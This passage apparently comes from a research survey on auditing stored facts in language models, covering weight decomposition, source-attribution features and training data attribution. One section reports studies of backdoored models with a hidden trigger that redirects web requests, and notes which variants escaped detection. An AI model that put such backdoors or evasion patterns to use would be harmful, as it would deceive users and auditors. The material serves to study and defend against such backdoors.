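*Parameter decomposition* applies the idea of a dictionary to the weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix into pieces of the form $uv^\top$, the same form as the link between the film and its director.

Many different sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, so their method, VPD, adds two requirements. Only a few pieces should matter for any one token, and switching off the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, should barely change the output. A small network estimates which pieces matter at each token. During training, an adversarial search looks for the most damaging way to switch off the supposedly unimportant pieces, and VPD penalises the damage it finds.

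VPD split a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 live pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. With every piece switched on, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the important pieces, it was 2.94 to 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8–12% of its training. Models may learn rare facts later than common patterns. If so, the important pieces alone could miss much of what an auditor is looking for.

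The count of live pieces can also miss pieces that store rare facts. A piece counts as live only if its average importance is above one in a million, so one that stored the director of an obscure film and mattered on one token in a billion would count as dead. The detailed case studies concern grammar and punctuation, such as closing brackets and choosing between "his" and "her", so they don't show whether VPD can isolate a single fact.

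Newer work has moved to larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) introduced a method that learns features and pieces of the weights together and pairs them, so that each piece is switched on only when its feature is active. The method uses the activations to choose among the many possible ways to split the weights.

In a test of whether the pieces were interpretable, a language model saw four passages that activate one piece and one that activates a different piece, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On one matrix from Qwen-3-8B, the model succeeded 57% of the time with the new method's pieces and 22% with VPD's. On one from Gemma 2 2B, the rates were 62% and 20%. Removing pieces linked to a chosen feature in the Qwen matrix was also 6.7 times as specific as removing random pieces, but it still changed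 the chosen feature only about 5% as much as it changed the other features.

Cao and colleagues also split all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces. One piece in the seventh layer is active in passages about NBC, ABC and Fox, and it feeds another piece that is active in news-related passages generally. This comes close to stored knowledge, but it concerns a category of organisations rather than a fact about one of them. They also found a piece for "a token that follows a name" rather than the more specific "a token that follows John". The pieces found so far seem coarser than single facts. Activations also determine when each piece is switched on, so the auditor again needs suitable text.

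### Language models that read weights

Another approach is to give the weights to a language model and have it work out what they do. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell from a small network's 17,253 weights which game the network had learned to play. It got all four games right.

Goedecke (2026) explains in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that the inputs of these networks are labelled squares on a grid, so the sizes of the first layer's weights form a rough map of where the player and the moving objects appear. The residual stream of a language model has no such labels. Honnibal (2026) reports in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra failed to spot a version of a 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model trained to be sycophantic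 when it had only the weights and the ability to write code. It succeeded once it could see the model's attention patterns on a few texts.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) set Astra a narrower task on the same small Gemma model. Bulut fine-tuned many copies of the model to write code for web requests. Some copies also learned a hidden rule that if the prompt contains a secret phrase, the code should send its request to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

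A script subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned copy, finds the tokens the difference affects most, and summarises the result in 80 rows on one page. In one case, a row showed that fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test". This had not happened in any of 22 clean copies. Astra read the page, six example tasks and a short brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to change, then judged whether the fine-tuning had also changed something relevant to security.

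| Fine-tuned copies | Flagged by Astra |
|---|---|
| Hidden redirect | 40 of 47 |
| Clean | 7 of 320 |
| Hidden redirect, with the revealing rows removed | 0 of 47 |
| Hidden redirect, with other rows removed | 41 of 47 |
| Hidden redirect, which the brief allows | 1 of 47 |
| Hidden change of one character in the address | 0 of 12 |
| Hidden redirect, trained as a small add-on (LoRA adapter) | 0 of 48 |

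The detection rate was 85% and the false-positive rate was 2.2%. Astra described the change correctly in all 40 cases. If one fine-tuned model in 100 had such a rule, 10,000 reviews would produce 85 correct flags and about 217 false ones, so an auditor would need to check each flag with other tests.

The page shows the effect of the hidden rule but cannot show the secret phrase. It also worked mainly for the kind of change Bulut designed it for. A simple script that read the same page did almost as well as Astra, and the difference was not statistically significant. When Astra instead saw how the two models' predictions differed on the six example tasks, without the secret phrase, it caught 46 of 47 redirects and 41 of 48 add-ons. Reading the weights therefore had no advantage over running the models, even in this favourable case.

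A hidden rule is much easier to find when the altered model can be compared with the original. In an earlier test by Bulut, a language model picked out the copy with the hidden rule in all 17 pairs of one altered and one clean copy, but flagged only 2 of 17 when it judged each model alone. Subtracting one version from another cancels everything they have in common, including nearly all the facts they store. The clean copies then show which of the remaining changes are routine. In a single model, the hidden rule is one association among millions, and nothing marks it as unusual. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) also looks for hidden behaviours by comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model.

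When a model learned a fact in its original training, an auditor rarely has a comparison model to subtract from it. The ideal comparison would be an otherwise identical model that had never learned who directed 12 Angry Men. Copies that developers save during training come closest, but the model learns many other things between one copy and the next.

A comparison also shows only what the training changed. Bulut fine-tuned some copies on tasks that openly required ".invalid" addresses, with no hidden rule, and a form of the word "invalid" appeared on only 2 of their 736 pages. This is probably because the original model could already write such addresses when asked. Similarly, fine-tuning a model on an essay about Lumet might leave little trace of his films if the model had already stored facts about them.

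## Can features tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from the weights?

When a prompt contains an encyclopedia article about 12 Angry Men, the answer "Sidney Lumet" could come from the article or from the model's weights. An auditor needs to know which happened, because a copied name is not evidence that the model has stored anything. Companies whose chatbots are meant to answer from retrieved documents worry instead that the model may answer from its weights.

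Some features track whether a model takes its answer from the prompt or from its weights. But researchers selected them in an artificial situation, where a passage in the prompt contradicts what the model learned, and there is little evidence that they still work when the two agree.

### Making the two sources disagree

The usual experiment gives the model a false passage, such as one naming Billy Wilder as the director of our film, and checks whether the model repeats the false claim. Tighidet and colleagues used this design in 2024 to look for signs of the source in a model's activations. They chose false answers to which the model gave very low probability, so these were very unlikely to have come from the weights. They discarded any reply that matched neither the false answer nor the model's original one. They then trained probes to predict which source the model would use and tested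 them on kinds of fact that were absent from the probes' training data. The best probe, which used activations from Pythia 1.4B at the end of the question's relation (such as "is a citizen of"), was right 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes at the first token of the prompt did no better than guessing, as expected, because the model has not yet processed the false part of the statement at that point.

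### How SpARE chooses its features

Those probes used ordinary activations. In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with feature dictionaries for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Their method, SpARE, finds features associated with using the prompt or the weights, then uses those features to change which source the model relies on.

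To build SpARE, researchers took prompts containing a false passage and sorted them by whether the model gave the passage's answer or its own. For each prompt, they recorded the feature strengths at the last token, just before the answer. They then ranked features by *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing a feature's strength reduces uncertainty about which answer the model will give. They kept the highest-ranked features and assigned each one to the source, passage or weights, for which its average strength was higher. For Gemma, this left fewer than 0.05% of the features in the six layers used.

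To steer the model towards its memory, SpARE weakens the passage features and strengthens the memory features. Let $z_i$ be the current strength of feature $i$. Let $c_i$ be the average strength of a passage feature when the model follows the passage, and $m_i$ the average strength of a memory feature when it follows its memory. The amounts to remove and add are

$$z_i^- = \min(z_i,\, c_i) \qquad\qquad z_i^+ = \max(m_i - z_i,\, 0)$$

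SpARE removes 2 from a passage feature with strength 3 and an average of 2, and adds 1 to a memory feature with strength 0.5 and an average of 1.5. It uses the features' directions to convert these changes into a vector, which it multiplies by a chosen factor and adds to the residual stream. Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing the model's vector with an edited reconstruction, but accuracy fell almost to zero. The part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct evidently matters for answering these questions.

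On NQSwap, a set of questions with contradicting passages, Llama 3 8B gave the answer from memory 27% of the time without steering and 48% when steered towards memory. Steering it towards the passage raised the share of passage answers from 43% to 78%. Steering also produced gains in both directions for the other models and on a second dataset, Macnoise. Putting examples of the desired behavior in the prompt worked nearly as well for Llama 3 8B on NQSwap, reaching 44% for memory answers and 73% for passage answers.

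SpARE needs to both remove and add features to work. When Zhao and colleagues only removed features, the model gave neither the answer in the prompt nor the one in its weights, and when they only added features, it did worse than without steering. They take the first result as a sign that SpARE had removed the original behavior. It could also mean that the removed features help the model to answer at all, which would make them a poor indicator of where an answer came from.

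### Fewer features and fewer side effects

SpARE can select more than 50 features in a single layer. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (September 2026), Zhang, Sun and colleagues steered such features one at a time in Gemma 2 9B and found that a few worked better alone than the whole set together. In one layer, the most effective feature ranked fairly low on mutual information. A feature can correlate with the choice of source just because a more important feature activates it.

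Their key-path method therefore selects features by their effects on one another. It strengthens each candidate alone and records which features in the same and later layers increase most. Features that many other candidates strengthen count as key features. The method then finds the layer where a single key feature has the largest effect on the answer, and steers the key features in that layer and all earlier layers, between 8 and 15 in total.

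Zhang and colleagues tested only one direction, making the model follow a passage it had previously ignored. Averaged over three models and two datasets, the key-path method succeeded on 67% of questions and SpARE on 57%. More than half of that gap comes from Gemma on Macnoise, where the figures were 76% and 43%. Zhang and colleagues think SpARE was editing the wrong layers in that case. Elsewhere, the gain was 2 to 10 percentage points.

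The difference in side effects may matter more to an auditor. Zhang and colleagues also steered the models towards the passage when it agreed with the models' stored answer. Both sources then give the same answer, so changing only the source should not affect accuracy. Without steering, the models got at least 99% of these questions right. Accuracy fell to between 77% and 95% with SpARE, but only to between 95% and 99% with the key-path method. Steering with SpARE's features, at the strengths used, must therefore have changed something besides which source the models drew on.

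The two methods were also tested on a harder dataset, whose passages are written entirely around a false answer. With settings chosen on the simpler datasets, SpARE lowered the two Llama models' scores from about 50% to 11–22%, while the key-path method raised them to 58–61%. So features that correlate with a choice of source in one kind of conflict may not control it in another, although features with a strong causal role seem to transfer better.

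### Copying is easier to induce than recall

In *To Copy or Not to Copy* (January 2026), Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson steered the same choice without a dictionary. They wrote pairs of sentences, one relevant to the question and one irrelevant, that contain the same false answer. For a question about Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, the relevant sentence places the ridge in the Americas, and the irrelevant one mentions the Americas as a source of heirloom seeds. They averaged the activations at the false answer for each kind of sentence, then subtracted the relevant average from the irrelevant one. Adding the resulting vector makes a model treat the false answer as irrelevant and recall its own answer, while subtracting the vector makes the model copy the false one.

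They tested three small models on questions from a dataset called PopQA. With an authoritative false statement in the prompt, the models almost never gave the true answer. Adding 30 times the vector raised the share of true answers to 66% in Gemma 2 2B, 74% in T5Gemma 2B and 25% in OLMo 2 1B. The opposite test used vague sentences that mentioned the false answer, and the models normally ignored these sentences. Subtracting 3 times the vector made the models copy the false answer in up to 34%, 46% and 15% of cases, respectively.

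The success rates are higher for recall, but the two tests used different prompts, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Copying was easier in other ways. It took a tenth of the steering strength, did little harm to fluency and worked when Farahani and colleagues edited the subject, the false answer or the last token. Recall returned only when they edited the false answer, and fluency suffered. The prompt may have made recall harder, because it told the models to copy an answer from the passage if there was one. But Zhao and colleagues also found it harder to steer models towards memory than towards the passage.

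Farahani and colleagues describe SpARE as controlling, at a high level, whether the model answers from the prompt or from its weights, whereas their own edit can direct the model to a particular word. Neither method identifies a stored fact. A "memory" feature that is active for 12 Angry Men would also be active for Elkhorn Ridge if the model answered both questions from its weights.

### When the passage and the weights agree

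If an article about 12 Angry Men is truthful, the passage and the weights both supply "Lumet", so the conflict that SpARE used to select its features is missing. A feature that was strong when the model followed a false passage might represent copying in general, and could then still be informative. But a feature that was strong when the model kept to its own answer might represent something like "this passage is wrong". It would then be inactive with a truthful article, whether the model copied the name or recalled it. The selection method can't distinguish these possibilities because it only compares prompts that contain a contradiction.

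Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) make a similar objection in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. They argue that probes trained on conflicts mix up where an answer came from with how the model resolves a contradiction, so they trained probes on cases where only one source was available. If a model could name an entity without help, they removed every mention of it from a Wikipedia passage, so the model had to recall the name. If it couldn't, they left the name in for the model to read.

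Brink and colleagues' probes scored up to 0.96 on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so wording explains some of the probes' success. But the probes also outscored those of Tighidet and colleagues on contradicting prompts, 0.77 to 0.81 against 0.64 to 0.76, even though their training included no contradictions. When Brink and colleagues paired a fact the model knew with an unrelated passage, a probe still attributed 92% of answers to memory, so it was not just detecting that a passage was present.

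When the passage and the weights could both supply the answer, the probe attributed 87% of answers to the passage. This may well be right, since models usually follow the passage when the two conflict. But Brink and colleagues could not check this, because they had no independent record of which source the model used in these cases.

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also uses features, but to look for answers that are inconsistent with a passage, which is a different problem from telling whether an answer came from the passage. If a model recalls "Lumet" and the article also names Lumet, the answer is consistent with the article even if the model didn't use the article.

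### Citations to passages the model did not use

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (November 2026), in *Cited but Unused*, studied this problem in systems that retrieve passages and cite them. They gave each model 800 questions with five retrieved passages per question and looked for a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced this value with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. They labelled the claim as drawn from context if the model reported the false value, and as drawn from memory if it repeated the original. They discarded most cases where the model gave both values or neither.

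One question was who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*. The edited passages dated the film to 1952, but the model wrote the true date, 1977, and cited three of those passages. But when asked about the first iPhone, it followed the edited passages and dated the phone to 1967.

Abbas and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model, and labelled between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims as drawn from memory. The share generally rose with size among the Qwen models. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the memory-based claims carried a citation, so a citation did not indicate that the model had used the passage.

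These labels are useful but imperfect. In an earlier version of the experiment, Abbas and colleagues forgot to edit the passages' titles, so a model could still read the true value there. Fixing this cut the memory share for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.7% to 8.2%. The share also depends on how implausible the false date is. For the same model, it was 4.6% when the researchers moved the date by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. The labels therefore partly measure how readily the model rejects an absurd date. The majority vote of three human annotators matched 83% of the labels they checked for the largest Qwen model.

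Abbas and colleagues then asked whether anything could reveal the source without editing the passages and generating a new answer. They measured the probability of the disputed value and the *entropy* at that point in the answer, both with and without the passages in the prompt. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. The table gives the entropy results as AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

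| Model | Claims from memory | Entropy with passages | Entropy without passages | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

With the passages present, entropy did not help identify the source of a claim, and the probability of the value gave almost identical results. The 0.19 for the smallest model rests on only six memory-based claims. Without the passages, both measurements became informative. Depending on the model, 33% to 84% of the memory-based values could still be produced without the passages, compared with 10% to 60% of the context-based ones, and the memory-based share was higher in every model.

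The study tested ten methods. Those that compared the model's probabilities at the disputed value with and without passages did best, with an average AUROC of 0.79. Averaging the comparison over the whole sentence lowered this to between 0.67 and 0.70, because most words in a sentence have nothing to do with the disputed date. Removing one passage at a time gave about 0.61. Having another model judge whether a passage supports the claim, the standard check on citations, gave 0.51.

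All ten methods used either the model's output probabilities or the text alone, so their chance-level result doesn't extend to SAE features or other readings of the activations. Abbas and colleagues say that activations could carry information that the output lacks. The probes of Tighidet and colleagues and of Brink and colleagues both worked when the passage was in the prompt, which suggests that activations do carry such information, at least when the sources conflict.

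### Comparing runs with and without the passage

Comparing runs with and without the passage helps because the passage makes the model confident whether or not it already knew the answer. Suppose a model asked who directed 12 Angry Men gives "Lumet" a probability of 0.90 without the passage and 0.98 with it. For an obscure film it never learned about, the probability of the director's name might go from 0.02 to 0.97. An auditor who saw only the runs with the passage would see 0.98 and 0.97 and couldn't tell the two cases apart. The increases, 0.08 and 0.95, show that the model needed the passage for the obscure film but not for 12 Angry Men.

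But a model that doesn't need a passage may still use it. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce 220 of the disputed values without any passages, yet it followed the edited passages for 191 of them. Its memory share was 13.2% among the values it knew and 2.9% among those it did not, so knowing a value made answering from memory more likely, but still uncommon. Among the known values alone, AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.65. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the comparison measures what the model knew rather than what it used, which is what the auditor wants to know.

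The best version is also too inaccurate to act on. Memory-based claims are rare, and even among the claims that looked most suspicious, at most 45% came from memory. In practice, a detector also wouldn't be given the value to examine. When it had to check every number in the answer, its AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran nine models with and without a Wikipedia passage and measured how far the activations at the last token moved along one chosen direction per layer. A classifier trained on these distances predicted whether the passage had probably been in the model's training data, with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.95. Adding measurements of the output made almost no difference.

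Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing activations when the passage and the weights agree, but its labels record only whether a passage was probably in the training data. A model may have been trained on a passage and still take its answer from the copy in the prompt. Yu and colleagues accept that their method can't identify the source of an individual answer. The passages labelled as seen were also older, dating from before March 2017, while the others dated from after February 2018. Most of the result held when the passages were matched by topic, but the method did no better than guessing on another benchmark built from Wikipedia, which Yu and colleagues attribute to how that benchmark was divided.

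An auditor could make the same comparison with a feature dictionary and list the features that change when the article is removed. The features' labels might make the difference easier to understand. If the "Sidney Lumet" feature was active in both runs, for example, the model probably already associates him with the film. But it would still be unclear whether the model used that association when the article was in the prompt.

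In some cases the answer may not have a single source. The model could retrieve "Lumet" from its weights when it processes the film's title while its attention layers also copy the name from the article, and either contribution might be enough to produce the answer. Removing only one would then leave the answer unchanged, and replacing the article's "Lumet" with "Wilder" would create a conflict between the two sources that didn't exist with the original article. An auditor who only wants to know whether the model has stored the fact can avoid this problem by asking the question again without the article.

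## Can a stored fact be traced to the training text that taught it?

Asking a model who directed 12 Angry Men, without giving it the article, can show that it has stored the fact, but not which training text taught it. Tracing a fact to its source could help a publisher in a copyright dispute, or help a developer find the pages that taught a model something false. Researchers have several ways to look for a source, but most find documents relevant to the fact, not necessarily the ones that taught it.

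### Why a feature doesn't identify its source

Activations depend only on the prompt and the weights, so a feature can carry information about a fact's source only if the weights do. Training adds up small changes from a great many documents and keeps only the total, which makes the source hard to recover.

Suppose a single weight links *12 Angry Men* to Lumet. It starts at 0, and each training document that names him as the director raises it by 0.01. Training one model on a hundred newspaper reviews would bring the weight to 1, and so would training another on a hundred encyclopedia entries. If the two models were otherwise identical, they would have the same activations and features, and nobody could tell by inspecting them which one was trained on the reviews.

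Real reviews and encyclopedia entries differ in style and in what else they contain, so training on them would produce somewhat different weights. But dictionary training doesn't require a "Sidney Lumet" feature to record those differences. Researchers label a feature using passages that activate it when the finished model reads them, and those passages may not be its sources. A review written after training ended could activate the feature more strongly than any other text.

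### Models keep some trace of when they learned something

The order of training does leave a trace, though the one-weight example ignores it. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people in six stages, with different people in each stage. They replaced the names with random strings so the model couldn't use anything it already knew. Then they asked it a new kind of question about each person and averaged its activations across the people from each stage. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay roughly on a straight line, in the order of training.

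A probe could distinguish people from the first and last stages with over 90% accuracy, including people it had not been trained on. Guessing would give 50%. With more natural made-up names, such as "prickly cyan mouse", accuracy was about 80%.

The trace seems to reflect mainly how recently the model last saw the material. When the researchers trained again on an earlier stage, that stage's average moved to the recent end of the line. More training on a stage moved its average in the same direction. Another 30 passes over all six sets mixed together reduced the probe's accuracy to 60–63%. The model had by then seen all six sets equally recently, and the researchers could not fully explain why any trace survived. The direction that separates people the model has seen from people it hasn't also put the stages in order. The known-entity features that Ferrando and colleagues found may therefore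 partly reflect how recently a model saw a name.

So two sources of the same fact could leave distinguishable activations if the model read one much later than the other. But this difference would show only roughly when the model read the source, not which document it was. Each training stage contained around 10,000 questions and answers, so even identifying the stage perfectly would leave around 10,000 candidates. Developers usually shuffle most of their training text, so mentions of a famous film are scattered throughout and a fact about it has no single date. The probe also needed thousands of other people whose training stage was already known.

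### Teaching a model to cite its training data

Developers can also train a model to store information about its sources. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave each training document an identifier and trained a model to produce the right one after its answer. They used 100,000 short documents of invented biographical facts, with identifiers made from the surnames in each document, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". Half of the documents were used to teach the model to cite, and the other half to test it.

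When a document's identifier followed every sentence, the model's first choice of document was right for 47% of the questions it answered correctly. When the identifier appeared only once per document, the model mostly failed to cite unless it first recited the rest of the document, probably because it had linked the identifier to the document as a whole rather than to the separate facts in it.

Each fact in this test appeared in only one document, apart from reshuffled copies, so there was a single correct source. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead used Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, with titles as identifiers. When the researchers simply appended the title to each document, only 2.4% of Qwen 2.5 7B's citations were correct on questions about scientific papers. The share rose to 32.6% after they generated questions and answers that linked facts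 to titles in both directions, which came to about seven times as much text as the original documents.

That is a large improvement, but a correct citation doesn't show that the cited paper taught the model the answer. A version of the model that skipped the extra training on the papers scored 65.9 out of 100 for answer accuracy, and the fully trained version scored 66.6. The extra training apparently taught the model to attach titles to its answers without making the answers much more accurate. Similarly, a model that learned about Lumet from film reviews could learn to cite an encyclopedia entry for the fact.

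The method also works only for models whose developers plan for it. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to cite scientific papers from memory, none of its citations matched the right paper.

### What it would mean for a document to teach a fact

*Training data attribution* replaces the question of which document taught a fact with a counterfactual that researchers can test: how would the answer change if the model had trained without a certain document? Let $S$ be the full training set, $A$ a group of documents in it, and $q$ a query paired with its correct answer. The effect of $A$ is

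$$\delta_q(A) = \mathcal{L}(q;\, S \text{ without } A) - \mathcal{L}(q;\, S)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. If $\delta$ is positive, removing the documents makes the answer less likely.

To compute this for every document, researchers would have to retrain the model once per document. *Influence functions* estimate the effect from the finished model instead. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula, which scores the influence of a training document $z$ on a query $q$ as

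$$\mathcal{I}(z, q) = \nabla \mathcal{L}(q)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z)$$

- $\nabla \mathcal{L}(z)$ is the *gradient* for the document. It has one number per weight, which measures how the loss on $z$ changes as that weight changes. Training on $z$ pushes the weights in the opposite direction, to lower the loss.
- $\nabla \mathcal{L}(q)$ is the gradient for the query, here our film prompt followed by "Lumet". If it is similar to the document's gradient, training on the document also makes "Lumet" more likely.
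- $H$ is the *Hessian*, a matrix that describes how steeply the average training loss rises when the weights move away from their final values. Multiplying by its inverse, $H^{-1}$, shrinks the effect of a push that the rest of the training data would resist.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). A review has the gradient (1, 0) and an encyclopedia entry has (0, 1), so both would score 1 if we ignored the Hessian $H$. But suppose the loss rises steeply along the first weight and gently along the second, so that $H$ has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The review then scores 1/10 = 0.1, and the entry scores 1/0.1 = 10. The entry scores higher because other documents constrain the second weight much less than the first, so removing the entry would shift the second weight further than removing the review would shift the first.

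For a model with 8 billion weights, $H$ would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so nobody can compute it in full. The simplest approximation leaves $H$ out. Others compress the gradients or treat blocks of weights separately. Even with an exact $H$, the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models. The effect of one document is hard to measure even by retraining without it, because two training runs can differ by chance.

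Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions identify the text a model learned from. They trained some small GPT-2-style models on a full corpus and others on the same corpus without the sentences relevant to a particular fact or grammatical pattern. If only the models trained on the full corpus learned the fact, it must have come from the removed sentences, so the researchers could check whether those sentences scored highly. On average, the highest-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact, and the results varied with the method and model size.

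The two training runs are stronger evidence of origin than the scores they were meant to check. But they trace a fact only to a group of sentences, and repeating the runs for every fact in a large model would take far too much computation.

### A thousand documents that state the same fact

Say that 1,000 documents name Lumet as the director of 12 Angry Men, and that any 50 of them are enough for the model to learn it. For simplicity, let the loss be 0 if the model knows the answer and 1 if it doesn't. Removing one document leaves 999, so the model still learns the fact:

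$$\delta(\text{one document}) = 0 - 0 = 0 \qquad\qquad \delta(\text{all 1,000}) = 1 - 0 = 1$$

Removing any one document has no effect, but the model would not have learned the fact if all of them had been removed. The individual effects therefore add up to 0, while the joint effect is 1. An auditor could remove as many as 950 of the documents and still see no change.

The credit can be divided equally using *Shapley values*, a method from game theory that averages the effect of adding a document over every order in which the documents could arrive. Each document would get 1/1,000 of the credit. That might be a fair way to pay the publishers, but it doesn't identify which documents taught the model, since by assumption any 50 would have been enough to teach it the fact.

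Real models learn more gradually than this, but redundancy does make influence scores less reliable. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, for example that a made-up function always returns a certain value. They varied the number of documents that taught each fact and measured what share of those documents an attribution method ranked at the top. With one document per fact, a widely used method called TRAK ranked it at the top about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK ranked less than 10% of them at the top. For EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian more closely, the share fell from 70% to 45%.

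Part of the problem lies in the gradient. If the model gives a token the probability $p$, then

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{standard}} = (1 - p)\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{log-odds}}$$

where the log-odds loss is $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. When a model has learned to predict "Lumet" in a document with 99% probability, the factor $1-p$ is only 0.01. The most relevant token therefore adds very little to the document's score, and less predictable but irrelevant words can drown it out. Yu, Wang and colleagues removed this factor and scored each document by its few highest-scoring tokens. Across several methods and settings, this found 35 to 72 percentage points more of the right documents. In one test with 50 documents per fact, the share rose from 1% to 100%.

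So redundancy doesn't necessarily stop an auditor from finding all the documents that support a fact, at least when the fact is invented and the documents are few. But the benchmark counts every supporting document as a correct source, so it doesn't show that the model needed any one of them.

### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found that the passages with the most influence on a model's answer often don't state that answer. They used a model with 8 billion parameters and searched all 365 million passages of its training text for the sources of about 5,400 facts. Even in compressed form, the gradients for these passages took up 87 terabytes.

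The researchers compared BM25, a standard search formula that looks for passages sharing words with the query, with TrackStar, their own version of influence functions. They used a language model to check whether each retrieved passage stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the model being studied for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

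| Top ten passages for each fact | BM25 | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Facts for which at least one passage states the fact | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Average rise in the answer's probability per passage | 0.83 points | 2.11 points |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but much worse at finding passages that change the answer. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even those labelled as stating the fact raised the probability of the answer by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose.

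Many of TrackStar's passages support an answer indirectly. For a query about the native language of a man with a Dutch name, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. For a query about Alemayehu Shumye, who died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about someone else called Alemayehu. Other passages look like noise. The top result for the city where Cadillac was founded was a blurb for a gaming podcast. For our film, the most influential passages might be about Lumet's other courtroom dramas, or might just mention his name often.

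Which of the two kinds of search an auditor needs depends on the purpose of the audit. Someone checking whether a fact appeared in a publisher's article in the training data needs the passages that state it. A developer who wants to correct a wrong answer may need the passages that influenced the answer, because the model could have guessed from partial information. Chang and colleagues looked at about 1,600 answers that their benchmark marked wrong and found a supporting passage for 28.5% of them. Many of those answers were correct alternatives, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was comedian.

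The influence measure is also biased, because it tests what a passage adds at the end of training. Once a model has learned a fact well, training on another passage that states it changes the model little. If the model learned about Lumet from an encyclopedia entry early in training, that entry might score lower than a passage the model still predicted poorly. Chang and colleagues suspect that a similar effect explains why fewer of TrackStar's top passages stated the answer for very common facts. They also found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models grew and trained for longer, so the mismatch may be smaller in current models.

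### Looking for the same words

Searching the training data for the model's exact words takes much less computation than measuring influence. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), built at the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's OLMo models. The largest of these was trained on 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps those that are long or contain rare words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how many words they share with the whole conversation. This takes only about 4.5 seconds per answer because an index keeps the training text in sorted order. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and OLMoTrace displayed training documents with the same words.

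OLMoTrace requires the complete training data, which most leading developers don't publish. It finds training text that matches wording in the answer, but that text may not have caused the model to give the answer. The search doesn't examine the model itself, so if two models trained on the same data gave the same answer, OLMoTrace would return the same documents for both, even if one had learned the fact from them and the other had guessed. Liu and colleagues warn that users should not treat the matches as having caused the answer, or even as evidence that supports it.

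Exact matching can also miss a real source. *12 Angry Men* might appear in the training data as "Lumet's first feature, a jury drama", which shares few words with the model's reply. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar problem with code. Renaming the variables breaks a long match into short fragments that many files share, so the true source no longer ranks first. Short answers can match too many pages. The words "directed by Sidney Lumet" must appear on many pages about his other films, and when there are more than ten matches, OLMoTrace picks ten at random.

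### Using a feature as the target of attribution

A feature can't identify its sources, but it can tell an attribution method what to look for. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the query's loss with the strength of a direction $v$ in the model's activations, which can be a dictionary feature or a probe:

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = \nabla f_v(x)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z)$$

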